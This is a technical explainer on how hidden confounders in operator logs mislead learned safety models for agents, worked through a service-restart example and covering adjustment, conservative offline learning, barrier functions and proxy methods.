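# Confounding in logged data when learning models of what is safe for agents

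## How a log can make a dangerous action look safe

A safety model is a learned model that developers use to judge whether an action is safe, usually before an agent takes it. The agent may be a robot, a car or a program that manages other programs. The model typically learns from a log, which records situations, the actions someone took in them, and what happened next. The person or earlier program that took those actions is the operator, and the operator's rule for choosing actions, written down or not, is a policy. Hidden confounders are facts that influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome but are missing from the log. When they exist, a model can fit the log perfectly and still give the wrong risk for an action, or rate a dangerous action as safer than a safe one.

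Safety models take several forms. A risk predictor outputs a probability of harm. A constraint is a limit that the agent's plan must respect, and a safety filter blocks individual actions at execution. A world model predicts how the agent's surroundings will change after an action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, include a safety cost among the things such a model may predict, and they warn that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. *SafePred* (2026) uses a world model as a guardrail for agents that operate a computer. An approval classifier predicts whether a person would permit the action. It has many human decisions to learn from, but few of them are refusals. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

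Site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running, already produces logs of this kind. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent describes an alert about high memory use on a production service. The agent finds memory at 94%, retrieves a past incident that a restart resolved, and proposes another restart. An engineer approves it or, in autonomous mode, the agent restarts the service without approval. The audit trail records the agent's identity, the action, the time, the diagnosis or condition that led to the action, and the result. It does not record facts that the engineer considered but never typed.

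In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe how Google reconstructs the steps its human responders took ("restarted task y") from chat messages, incident notes and command lines, so that agents can learn from them. They write that reconstructing such a timeline by hand is slow and often incomplete. In their example of how much a missing detail can matter, taking a group of machines out of service may carry little risk on a normal day but a lot during a regional traffic peak.

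### The restart example

Suppose an agent must decide whether to restart a production service when the service's memory use is high. Its safety model learns from 1,000 past cases, all with the same alert and therefore the same recorded state. In half of them the service was fragile, perhaps because it held work in memory that a restart would destroy, or because it depended on a database that fails when every client reconnects at once. The engineers on call knew from experience which services were fragile, but nobody recorded this in the log.

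They restarted the service in 90% of the robust cases and in 10% of the fragile ones. Restarts fail in 1% of robust cases and 40% of fragile cases. Leaving the service alone fails in 5% and 10%. The expected counts are these:

| Service and action | Cases | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, restarted | 450 | 4.5 | 1% |
| Robust, left alone | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |
| Fragile, restarted | 50 | 20 | 40% |
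| Fragile, left alone | 450 | 45 | 10% |

The log does not record whether the service was robust or fragile, so a model that learns from it pools the two kinds of case. In the pooled data, there are 24.5 failures in 500 restarts, a logged risk of 4.9%. There are 47.5 failures in the 500 cases where the operators left the service alone, a logged risk of 9.5%, so restarting looks about half as risky as waiting.

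If the agent restarts the service in all 1,000 cases, 5 of the 500 robust services and 200 of the 500 fragile ones fail, so the true risk of a restart is 20.5%. If it leaves every service alone, 25 robust and 50 fragile services fail, which is a risk of 7.5%. Restarting is therefore the riskier action, although it has the lower risk in the log. Under a safety limit of 10%, the restart would be allowed because its logged risk is about half the limit, but its true risk is about twice the limit. An agent that always picks the action with the lower logged risk causes 205 failures, compared with 72 for the operators, who had the same services and alerts.

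The operators' skill at choosing which services to restart skewed the log, though they did nothing wrong. The log would have given the correct 20.5% if they had flipped a coin each time, but it would have given 1% if they had been flawless and restarted only robust services.

### Logged risk and true risk

The logged risk is P(harm | state, action), the share of bad outcomes among cases where the operator took the action in that state. The true risk is P(harm | state, do(action)), the share of bad outcomes if the action were taken in that state regardless of the hidden facts. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation to distinguish observing an action from causing it.

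A causal graph shows the difference between observing an action in the log and imposing it. The graph has four nodes, for the recorded state, the hidden fact, the action and the harm. The arrow from the action to the harm is the effect that a safety model should measure. The recorded state and the hidden fact each have arrows to both the action and the harm, because fragility influenced the engineers and also determines how restarts end. Even with the recorded state held fixed, two routes connect the action and the harm. One is the effect itself. The other runs back from the action to fragility and then forward to the harm, and it would produce a correlation even if restarts did nothing. Imposing the action removes every arrow that points into it, which cuts the second route. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) describes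 deployment as replacing the operator's way of choosing with a policy that depends only on the recorded situation.

In formulas, with u for the hidden fact, s for the state and a for the action, the two risks are sums that da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write for rewards and that work equally well for harm:

P(harm | s, a) = Σᵤ P(harm | s, a, u) × P(u | s, a)

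P(harm | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(harm | s, a, u) × P(u | s)

The logged risk and the true risk average the same failure rates, 1% for robust services and 40% for fragile ones, but weight them differently. Among logged restarts, 90% of services were robust and 10% fragile, so the logged risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. Among all services the split is even, so the true risk is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%. The two risks are equal when P(u | s, a) = P(u | s), meaning that the operator's choice gives no information about whether a service is robust or fragile.

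The 4.9% figure measures how often restarts fail when these engineers choose them. A manager should use it to forecast next month's failures under the same engineers, but it becomes unreliable once someone else starts choosing. Training a separate model on only the restarted cases doesn't help, because that also conditions on the action. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about medical models. It cites a review of 58 prognostic studies of patients on heart-lung machines. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, yet 11 stated that their main aim was to support the decision to start it.

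Confounding can also make a protective action look harmful. The PREDICT study used records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand to model the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The model gives a risk of 11% for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, but 8% for the same profile without the medication, so a safety filter built on it would block the drug. van Geloven and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include. Such episodes would have led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the patient's risk.

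The log understates an action's risk when operators keep the action for cases they privately know to be easy, as with the restarts, and overstates the risk when they use the action as a remedy in cases they know to be bad. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from systems that send each query to one of several language models. If the harder queries go to the larger model, a plain comparison of logged results makes that model look worse than it is.

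### Why more data does not help

If the log grows from 1,000 cases to a million, the standard error of the logged restart risk shrinks from about 1 percentage point to about 0.03 percentage points, but the estimate is still 15.6 points too low.

No algorithm can fix this from the log alone, because a different world can produce the same log. In this second world, no service is fragile, and operators decide whether to restart by flipping a coin. Restarts fail 4.9% of the time, and services left alone fail 9.5% of the time. Per 1,000 cases, the coin-flip world yields on average 24.5 failed restarts, 475.5 successful restarts, 47.5 failures without a restart, and 452.5 cases with neither a restart nor a failure. The world with fragile services yields the same four averages. A learning method that uses only the log must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, even though restarting is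 the safer choice in the coin-flip world and the more dangerous one in the other.

*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version for decisions that unfold over many steps. The proof uses two environments, each with two recorded states, two actions and a hidden factor with two values. One value of the hidden factor is rare in the first environment and common in the second. Operators often respond to that value with a certain action in the first environment, but seldom do in the second. These differences offset each other, so the logs are identical. Yet a new policy that ignores the hidden factor earns totals in the two environments that differ by 2εH, where H is the number of steps and ε, a number below one half, sets how unevenly the hidden factor's two values occur. With the paper's choice of ε = 1/2 − 1/H², ten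 steps give an ε of 0.49 and a gap of 9.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and even unlimited data would not reduce that gap.

The learner lacks identification, a proof that the log determines the true risk under stated assumptions. Frauen and colleagues distinguish this from estimation, which means getting a good number from a finite sample, and observe that without it, more examples only refine a biased estimate. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art methods perform worse in control tasks when key factors are hidden, and that adding good-quality logs does not help.

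An engineer could reasonably dismiss the coin-flip world because nobody restarts production services at random, but that knowledge comes from outside the log. Some outside input is always needed: an assumption about causes, a recorded stand-in for the hidden fact (a proxy), a limit on how much hidden facts could have influenced the operators, or an experiment.

### Problems that resemble confounding

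A fact can be missing from the log without confounding anything. Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, distinguish what the operator saw, what the log stores and what the agent will see in use. They note that most offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed log with no new interaction, assumes all three are the same. In their example, a driver judges from the weather that the road is slippery, the car's sensors miss this, and a learner that has only the sensor data learns the wrong dynamics. The confounding comes from the difference between what the driver saw and what the sensors recorded. If the driver had missed the ice too, it would still have caused accidents, but it would not have affected the driver's choices. Likewise, engineers who could not tell fragile services from robust ones would have produced a log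 that showed the correct restart risk.

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning worry most about poor coverage. A log with five restarts supports almost no conclusion about restarts, but if nothing were hidden, five hundred more of the same kind would be enough to draw one. The example log has 500 restarts and 500 cases without one, so its coverage of the recorded columns is excellent. Its coverage of combinations that involve a hidden variable can be far worse without anyone noticing. Flawless operators would never have restarted a fragile service, so the log could contain just as many restarts but no example of the one the agent most needs to avoid.

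Label noise means wrong entries in the outcome column. If one failure in five surfaced only after the engineers had closed the ticket, and was recorded as a success, the logged risks would fall to 3.9% and 7.6%. Rechecking old tickets could correct both figures, but it would not help with the restart log because every entry there is already correct.

Selection into the log is easier to mistake for confounding, because it also creates correlations between actions and outcomes that the actions' effects don't explain. Suppose teams open a record only when they restarted a service or when it failed. Every recorded case of leaving the service alone is then a failure, so the logged risk of doing so is 100%, even if operators chose by flipping coins. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a subtler version in phone apps that collected covid-19 data. Suppose people are likelier to use the app if they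 exercise little, or if they have symptoms or a recent contact. The active people in the data are then disproportionately those with symptoms or a recent contact, and exercise appears to raise the risk of infection. The hidden fact in the earlier restart example decides which action an operator takes, whereas in selection the action and the outcome, or things close to them, decide whether a case is recorded. The remedy for selection is to find the missing cases.

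Finally, distribution shift means that the agent works somewhere that differs from where the log was recorded. If 80% of services at a new company are fragile, a restart there fails 32.2% of the time, and even the correct rate from the old company, 20.5%, no longer applies. Liao and colleagues treat this separately from confounding. When only the mix of recorded situations changes, the best action in each situation stays the same, though rare situations may be hard to learn about. When the link from action to outcome changes, the best action can change too. A change in the share of fragile services looks like this second kind of shift to anyone who cannot see which services are fragile. The restart example involves no distribution shift, because the agent manages the same services the operators did, yet the logged risk is still misleading.

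In real logs, these problems will usually occur together. They are worth distinguishing because a repair for one can leave another unfixed.

### Hidden facts that pass and hidden facts that last

When an agent acts in sequences, it matters how long a hidden fact stays true. Kausik and colleagues call a hidden confounder memoryless if it is drawn anew at random at each step, depending at most on the current recorded state. Their examples are an accident during a medical treatment and a supply shock that moves the price of oil. The other extreme is a factor that never changes, such as a patient's genetic condition. For a service, a burst of traffic that only the engineer noticed is close to memoryless, while a design that cannot survive a restart persists.

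Persistence helps in one way, because if fragility lasts, each outcome carries some information about it. If we restart a randomly chosen service once and the restart goes well, the chance that the service is robust rises from 50% to 62%. A long enough history can reveal whether the service is fragile. Kausik and colleagues prove that when the hidden factor is fixed, a learner can recover a policy's true value by sorting whole histories into groups, estimating the policy's value within each group and averaging the results. The proof requires long histories, hidden types that behave measurably differently, and enough coverage of what the new policy would do. The method doesn't work for a memoryless factor such as bursts of traffic, because yesterday's burst can't be used to predict today's.

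A hidden fact that persists from step to step can also distort estimates when no operator acted on it. Suppose the engineers decided by coin flip whether to restart a service, so that the logged risk of one restart is correct at 20.5%, and an agent restarts the same service three times. A model that treats the attempts as independent puts the chance of at least one failure at 49.8%. If fragility persists, the true figure is 40.7%, because the failures are concentrated in the same services. The model errs on the cautious side here, but it won't always, and the error can be much larger. Kausik and colleagues construct a case in which the operators ignored the hidden factor and the new policy never takes an action more than twice as often as they did. The true value grows in proportion to the number of steps. Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that works backwards from the last step and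 treats the recorded state as complete, gives an estimate that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, even with infinite data.

Random choices by the operators are enough for the learner to estimate the risk of a single action correctly, but for a chain of actions it also needs a state that includes everything relevant from the past.

### The asthma patients

The best-known example of a model learning something dangerous from a log comes from medicine, though it is not quite the case of confounding that people often call it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method learned readable rules, including a rule that patients with a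 history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team decided against using them on patients. Because the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too, and nobody could read a network to find out what other patterns it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive care and look safe because of it. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler model that had also learned the asthma pattern but in which a person could find the weight for asthma and change it.

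Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. They found the asthma pattern again, along with two that the earlier project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk. They again suspected that early and aggressive care was the reason, and they repaired the model by deleting such terms or redrawing them by hand. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects that this fixes only a symptom. The model predicted survival under usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know what would happen if they sent the patient home, and correcting one weight does not make the model predict that. The objection seems right. Repair by hand also relies on somebody noticing that the pattern is odd. Any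 doctor would question the idea that asthma protects against pneumonia, but a restart risk of 4.9% would surprise nobody.

This example is missing a different kind of variable from the restart example. Asthma was one of the 46 recorded features, but the model left out the hospital's *response* to it, which lies on the path from asthma to survival. An unlogged protective response follows a recorded fact or action and reduces its harm, whereas a hidden common cause affects both the action and the outcome. As van Geloven and colleagues note, the patients behind the model were in hospital, so the data also had no examples of treatment at home, the action under consideration.

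An operations log can have the same flaw. Suppose that no service is fragile, that a bare restart fails 20% of the time, and that engineers always move users to another machine first, which reduces failures to 2%. If the log records the restarts but not the moves, the logged risk is 2%, but an agent that restarts without moving users will fail 20% of the time. Assigning restarts to the engineers at random would still give 2%, because they would still move users first. Randomising removes hidden common causes, but the engineers used no hidden knowledge in deciding when to restart, and the error comes from the unlogged move. To correct it, the log has to record the move, and the safety model has to treat "restart after moving users" and "restart" as different actions.

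## The case for learning conservatively from complete logs

If the log records every fact that influenced the operator, the logged risk equals the true risk, and ordinary machine learning can estimate it. Madapathi notes in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) that a generic model can then learn the effects of actions from logs "without any causal machinery" if the log covers the relevant situations and actions.

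An agent can do better than the operators it learns from if their log is complete. To be complete, the restart log would need only one more column, marking each service as robust or fragile. A model could then learn separate failure rates for the two kinds. An agent that restarted only the robust services would cause 55 failures in 1,000 cases, fewer than the engineers' 72.

Human operators rarely leave a complete log, because nobody can store what an engineer remembers. A developer can keep one for a language-model agent, which chooses its next action from the text in front of it (instructions, alerts, the output of earlier commands) plus a random draw, because all of that text can be stored. A fact that left no trace in the text, such as an impending disk failure, cannot have influenced the choice, so it does not bias the risk estimated from the log.

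Human approval can reintroduce confounding even when the log contains all of the agent's inputs. Suppose an agent proposed a restart in all 1,000 cases, and engineers refused 10% of the proposals for robust services and 90% of those for fragile ones. The log of what happened would be as misleading as before. A safety model that uses only part of the log has the same problem. If the agent held back because of one line in a long incident note, and the model uses only the memory figure and the service's name, that line is again a hidden confounder, even though the log contains it.

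When the full text is used, though, hardly any two situations are alike, so the log contains few examples of any given action in any given situation. Conservative methods are designed for this lack of coverage.

### Penalising unfamiliar actions

A cost value function, written Q_c(s, a), estimates the total future cost of taking action a in state s and following the agent's policy from then on. Cost means whatever the designers count as a safety violation. The learner fits the function to each logged step by requiring that

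Q_c(s, a) = c + γ × E[Q_c(s′, a′)]

where c is the cost recorded at that step, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the new policy would take there, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later costs.

The problem is that the new policy may pick an action a′ that no operator took in s′, and the network's value for that action is then a guess. Training favours actions with good estimated values, so it tends to select those whose estimates are too favourable, and a fixed log provides no new data to correct them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the need to judge never-seen actions the central danger of offline learning.

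Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, respond by treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe. They train a separate network to recognise actions that resemble those in the log. When the policy proposes one that does not, the training objective pushes its estimated cost up, with a weight that keeps growing until such actions exceed 1.5 times the permitted cost, l. The estimate of future reward then ignores any action whose estimated cost is over the limit:

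Q_r(s, a) = r + γ × E[1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ l) × Q_r(s′, a′)]

Here r is the recorded reward, and 1(·) equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The policy learns to pick the actions with the highest Q_r, again only from those within the cost limit.

A simpler approach would be to keep the new policy close to the operators' policy. Xu and colleagues reject this because the operators may have acted unsafely, and copying them would reproduce their violations. Deleting all data from unsafe policies would also discard steps that earned high rewards.

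The restart example shows what the penalty can achieve. Suppose the log records which services are fragile, and flawless operators restarted all 500 robust services and none of the fragile ones. The log has no example of restarting a fragile service, so an ordinary model might well apply the robust services' 1% failure rate to fragile ones. A model with the penalty treats the unfamiliar restart as too risky, so the agent correctly leaves fragile services alone without needing a failed restart to learn from.

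The cost estimates may not need to be very accurate. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which also uses a learned cost function to rule out actions, reports only slightly more violations when that function was trained for 20% of the usual steps.

### Marking the states from which safety can be maintained

Xu and colleagues limit the average total cost, so an agent can satisfy their constraint and still have an occasional accident. Control barrier functions aim to keep the agent safe at every step. A car speeding toward a wall is already unsafe, for practical purposes, if no braking or steering can prevent the crash. A barrier function B gives each state a number, and the states with B ≥ 0 should be those from which some sequence of actions avoids harm indefinitely.

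For that to hold, every state in the safe region needs at least one available action with

dB/dt + κ(B) ≥ 0

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. B may fall while it is large, but at the boundary, where B = 0, it may not fall at all, so the system never leaves the region. A safety filter built on B takes whatever action the agent proposes and replaces it with the nearest action that meets the condition.

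Engineers used to derive barrier functions by hand from equations of motion. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn them from logs, starting from the rule

B(xₜ) = min{ℓ(xₜ), max B(xₜ₊₁)}

where ℓ is negative in states that count as failures and the maximum runs over the available actions. A state is only as safe as its own margin or its best possible successor, whichever is worse. The log shows just one successor per step, the one that followed the operator's action. Using that alone would measure how safe the state was in the operator's hands. Tayal and colleagues therefore train with a loss that punishes underestimates of B more than overestimates, which pulls B towards the best successors that appear in the data without asking about actions nobody took.

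Tayal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle avoiding an obstacle. A policy that copied the log completed 48.9% of its episodes safely, and adding the learned filter raised this to 98.3%. FISOR, an earlier offline method that also learns a region of avoidable harm but has no filter at execution, reached 95.8%. The mathematical guarantee holds only when the barrier and the dynamics are exact, and they state that the learned barrier is not a verified certificate.

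Other versions are more cautious about unfamiliar states. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, sample random actions, predict the resulting states, and lower B there, so that the filter avoids both states known to be unsafe and states where it would be unreliable. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, work with logs from several mediocre controllers in which most states before a crash have no safety label. They label such a state safe only if the best action found there leads to a state that is both safe and familiar.

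The newest of these methods drops the numerical barrier. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with all states that are not violations and repeatedly remove those from which too few logged steps lead to a remaining state. A second model then estimates the probability that a proposed action leads back to one of the remaining states. Across 17 robot and driving tasks, their policy had the lowest average cost of the methods compared and stayed within the cost limit on every task. They prove that the procedure recovers the part of the safe region that operators' actions supported, if the same action in the same state always has the same result.

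### Safe behaviour from wrong rewards

Some striking evidence for conservative learning comes from agents trained on deliberately wrong rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards in standard logs of simulated robots with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by minus one. They trained about 16,000 agents in all, using five offline algorithms.

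One task, hopper, rewards a one-legged robot for moving forward quickly without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often outperformed both the policy that produced the log and a policy trained to copy it. They also stayed upright longer, although none of the wrong rewards was given for staying upright.

Li and colleagues explain the result with a small grid in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. During data collection, an episode ended when the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The learning algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is how often the log contains the action in the current state, and it assigns a very low value to anything outside the data. A path into the lava ends early, so it leads outside the data and gets a low value under any reward, while the longest paths in the log are those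 that reached the key.

They prove a general version. A sufficiently pessimistic learner acts as if it were also constrained to stay, over the long run, where the log has data. If every policy that stays there is a good one, the reward hardly matters. So if a log covers only safe states, and some safe policy can remain among them, the learned policy will, with high probability, visit only safe states. To test this, they deleted every step with a safety cost from a set of benchmark logs and ran two ordinary algorithms on the rest. Costs were generally low, except on tasks that involved circling, and overall performance was comparable to the best specialised method for each task.

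The effect depends heavily on how the log was produced. When a log mixed several policies, agents could stay within the data in many ways, some of them poor, and those trained with wrong rewards usually did worse than those trained with the true one. In the halfcheetah logs, where good and bad episodes alike last 1,000 steps, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the logged behavior.

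Later researchers have treated the effect as real and as a problem for benchmarks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same three wrong rewards to find logs on which the reward makes no difference, since those logs cannot be used to test whether a learned reward is good. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) adds a zero-reward score to every task for a similar reason, and observes that offline learners given only expert demonstrations largely ignore the reward and copy the demonstrations.

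This is partly encouraging for safety models, because operators' good judgement shapes which situations and actions appear in a log, and a pessimistic learner can inherit some of that judgement without anyone writing it down. But Li and colleagues also caution that the bias may conflict with the user's aims, in which case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour.

### A test with random actions

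If complete logs are enough, explicit causal structure should add little when nothing is hidden. Madapathi tested roughly this in simulated systems of 10 or 20 interacting variables. In about half of the 10,000 logged steps, the simulation set a randomly chosen variable to a random value, so no hidden fact could have influenced the choice. Each model then predicted three steps ahead for a planner, which discarded actions predicted to be unsafe and deferred if none remained.

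Madapathi scored violations on a scale where a planner with the true equations gets 0 and a planner that assumes actions change nothing gets 1. On the 10-variable systems, a model with a learned causal graph scored 0.25, against 0.31 for the best model without one. That difference is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in 8 of 15 paired runs. The gap was clearer for actions that set two variables at once (0.18 against 0.28), which never occurred in training, and on the two larger systems (0.41 against 0.53).

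An earlier version of the paper reported that its causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold relative to a Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Madapathi withdrew the claim after finding that the causal model had learned an empty graph in every run. The old task mainly tested whether a model could handle action values outside its training range. When the values were inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

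The corrected results fit the case for complete logs fairly well. With random actions and familiar choices, an ordinary model performed nearly as well as the causal one. The causal graph helped mostly with new combinations, which is a matter of coverage. However, no model came near the planner that had the true equations, and the study has no confounded log, so it cannot show how any of these models would perform on one.

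### When the misleading action is a common one

Pessimism guards against actions that are rare in the log, but a confounded action can be among the most common. In the original restart log, where fragility is unrecorded, a cautious engineer might add two standard errors to the logged risk of a restart, raising it from 4.9% to 6.9%. That is still only a third of the true risk, and more data would shrink the margin. Reaching the true risk would take a margin of about 16 standard errors. If that margin applied to both actions, it would not help, because leaving the service alone would also exceed the 10% safety limit and the agent has to do one or the other.

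Pessimism can even make the decision worse. Suppose 70% of the 1,000 services are robust instead of half, with the engineers' habits and all failure rates as before:

| Action | Cases | Logged risk | Logged risk plus two standard errors | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 660 | 2.8% | 4.1% | 12.7% |
| Leave alone | 340 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 6.5% |

Without the margin, both actions pass the 10% limit. With it, the safety model forbids leaving the service alone, which is the safer action, and still permits restarts. This happens because the penalty is smaller for actions that appear often in the logs, and the engineers restarted services often because they knew most could tolerate restarts.

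The barrier methods have a similar weakness. Hidden facts make the same recorded state and action end well on one day and badly on another, which breaks the assumption behind Wang and Zhang's proof. Their action model, trained on the original restart log, would estimate a 95.1% chance of a safe restart, but the true figure is 79.5%. Tayal and colleagues' loss gives extra weight to good outcomes on the reasoning that a better action produced them, though they acknowledge that luck can too. In the restart log, many good outcomes came from robust services that the engineers had picked out.

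### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

The error can grow when a model learns whole sequences of actions and outcomes and then generates actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and results, but not on what the expert was told, correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model then picks a box at random, it treats its choice as if an informed expert had made it, so it predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picked.

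A restart agent would go wrong in the same way. Engineers rarely restart fragile services, so an engineer's decision to restart one raises the probability that it is robust from 50% to 90%. The agent's own decision is not evidence of robustness, but a model trained on engineers' restarts treats it as if it were and predicts a 4.9% risk. If that restart succeeds and the agent considers another, the model counts both decisions as evidence, along with the success, and predicts 1.3%. The correct figure, based on the success alone, is 15.7%, so the model's underestimate has grown from a factor of four to a factor of twelve.

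Ortega and colleagues stress that this is "not a problem of data sparsity", since it would persist even if the dataset contained every possible sequence. They propose treating the model's past actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about facts the model could not observe. In a simulated game with five slot machines, a model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs shown, while a model that treated them as interventions moved towards the best machine in all three. The correction needs a causal model that includes the hidden fact, and Ortega and colleagues describe learning one from demonstrations alone as an open problem.

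Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that retraining a model on the results of its own actions removes the delusion, because the new data come from choices made without access to what the expert knew. But collecting that data requires letting the agent act, which a team that relies on a fixed log is trying to avoid.

Ortega and colleagues also give the best defense of complete logs. If the observations reveal what the expert knew, the model's own action provides no further evidence about it, and the delusion mostly disappears.

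### The error that remains with unlimited data

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, put a lower limit on the error of any world model that learns only from observation. They consider the best possible such model, one that has fitted an infinite log perfectly, and ask how far off its predictions are when an agent imposes the action. Its average squared error splits into two parts:

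error = unavoidable noise + (true average outcome − logged average outcome)²

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero around the true mean. More data cannot shrink the second part, since the model already matches the logged average exactly. For the restart, with failure counted as 1 and success as 0, the second part is (0.205 − 0.049)², or about 0.024. In a linear system where a hidden variable affects the outcome with strength γ, the second part grows with γ².

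The theorem is a short algebraic result that does not show how much confounding a real log contains. Song and Cai's experiments on agent benchmarks do not show this either, because they did not control the hidden facts. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent given the true causal structure succeeded 42.5% of the time, barely more than the 41.8% of an agent with no world model.

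Their synthetic test is more informative. As they raised γ from 0 to 1, the squared error of the observational model rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed near 0.040. The two models were almost equally accurate when γ was 0, which corresponds to a complete log.

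## The case for recovering true risk from recorded causes and proxies

A log can lack the hidden confounder and still determine the true risk, if it holds other facts whose causal relation to the confounder is known. The simplest method is back-door adjustment. The route through fragility in the restart example is a back-door route, and if a set of recorded facts x blocks every route of that kind, then

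P(harm | do(a)) = Σₓ P(harm | x, a) × P(x)

This sum replaces the hidden fact u in the sum for the true risk with recorded facts x, so we can compute every term from the log. The action must not have caused any of the facts in x, and the operator must sometimes have taken the action in every group. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, also requires consistency, meaning that the observed outcome is the outcome of the action taken. Consistency fails if "restart" in the log meant "move the users, then restart".

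The set x need not contain the hidden confounder itself. If the engineers learn about fragility only from a "do not restart" label, an agent's safety model can adjust for the label alone, because fragility could influence their choice only through the label.

Front-door adjustment works when no recorded facts block the back door, but the log records an intermediate step m through which the action does all its harm:

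P(harm | do(a)) = Σₘ P(m | a) × Σₐ′ P(harm | m, a′) × P(a′)

An agent could use this formula if restarts caused harm only by emptying a cache, and the log showed when caches emptied. The first factor is how often a restart empties the cache. The inner sum is the average harm from an empty cache, with restarted and untouched services weighted by their overall proportions. This weighting removes the effect of how engineers chose which services to restart. Fragility must not affect whether the cache empties, and caches must sometimes empty without a restart. The hardest condition to meet is that restarts cause harm in no other way. If a restart also destroys work held in memory, the formula leaves out that damage.

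Few human logs meet either set of conditions exactly. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui (2020) argue in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* that recorded facts are at best noisy proxies for the real confounders, and their approach, proximal causal learning, starts from that premise.

### Two noisy readings of fragility

Suppose the restart log contains two signs of fragility, a tag that the service's owners set when they created it and the result of a nightly configuration scan. Each sign is right for 80% of fragile services and 80% of robust ones, and their errors are independent. The engineers already know which services are fragile, so neither sign influences their decisions.

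Back-door adjustment underestimates the restart risk if it treats the scan as the missing column. Among restarted services, 2.1% of those the scan classifies as robust fail, against 13.0% of those it classifies as fragile. The scan classifies half of all services as robust, so the adjusted restart risk is 7.5%. That is higher than the logged 4.9%, but still under the 10% limit and below the 9.2% that the same adjustment gives for leaving services alone. Adjusting for both the tag and the scan gives 10.8%, about half the true 20.5%. The adjustment falls short because, even among services with the same readings, the engineers restarted the robust ones far more often.

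Proxy methods use the two readings differently. Call the tag z and the scan w. A bridge function h assigns a number to each scan result so that, for every value of the tag, the average of those numbers equals the failure rate:

E[harm | z, a] = Σ_w h(w, a) × P(w | z, a)

Every quantity here except h comes straight from the log. For restarts, the expected counts are these:

| Tag | Restarts | Scan says robust | Scan says fragile | Failures |
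|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 370 | 290 | 80 | 7.6 |
| Fragile | 130 | 80 | 50 | 16.9 |

The two rows give two equations:

290 × h(robust) + 80 × h(fragile) = 7.6

80 × h(robust) + 50 × h(fragile) = 16.9

The solution is h(robust) = −0.12 and h(fragile) = 0.53. The last step averages these values over all 1,000 cases, including those where nobody restarted anything. The scan gives each result half the time, so the average is 0.5 × (−0.12) + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.205, which is the true risk of a restart. The same calculation for leaving services alone gives the correct 7.5%.

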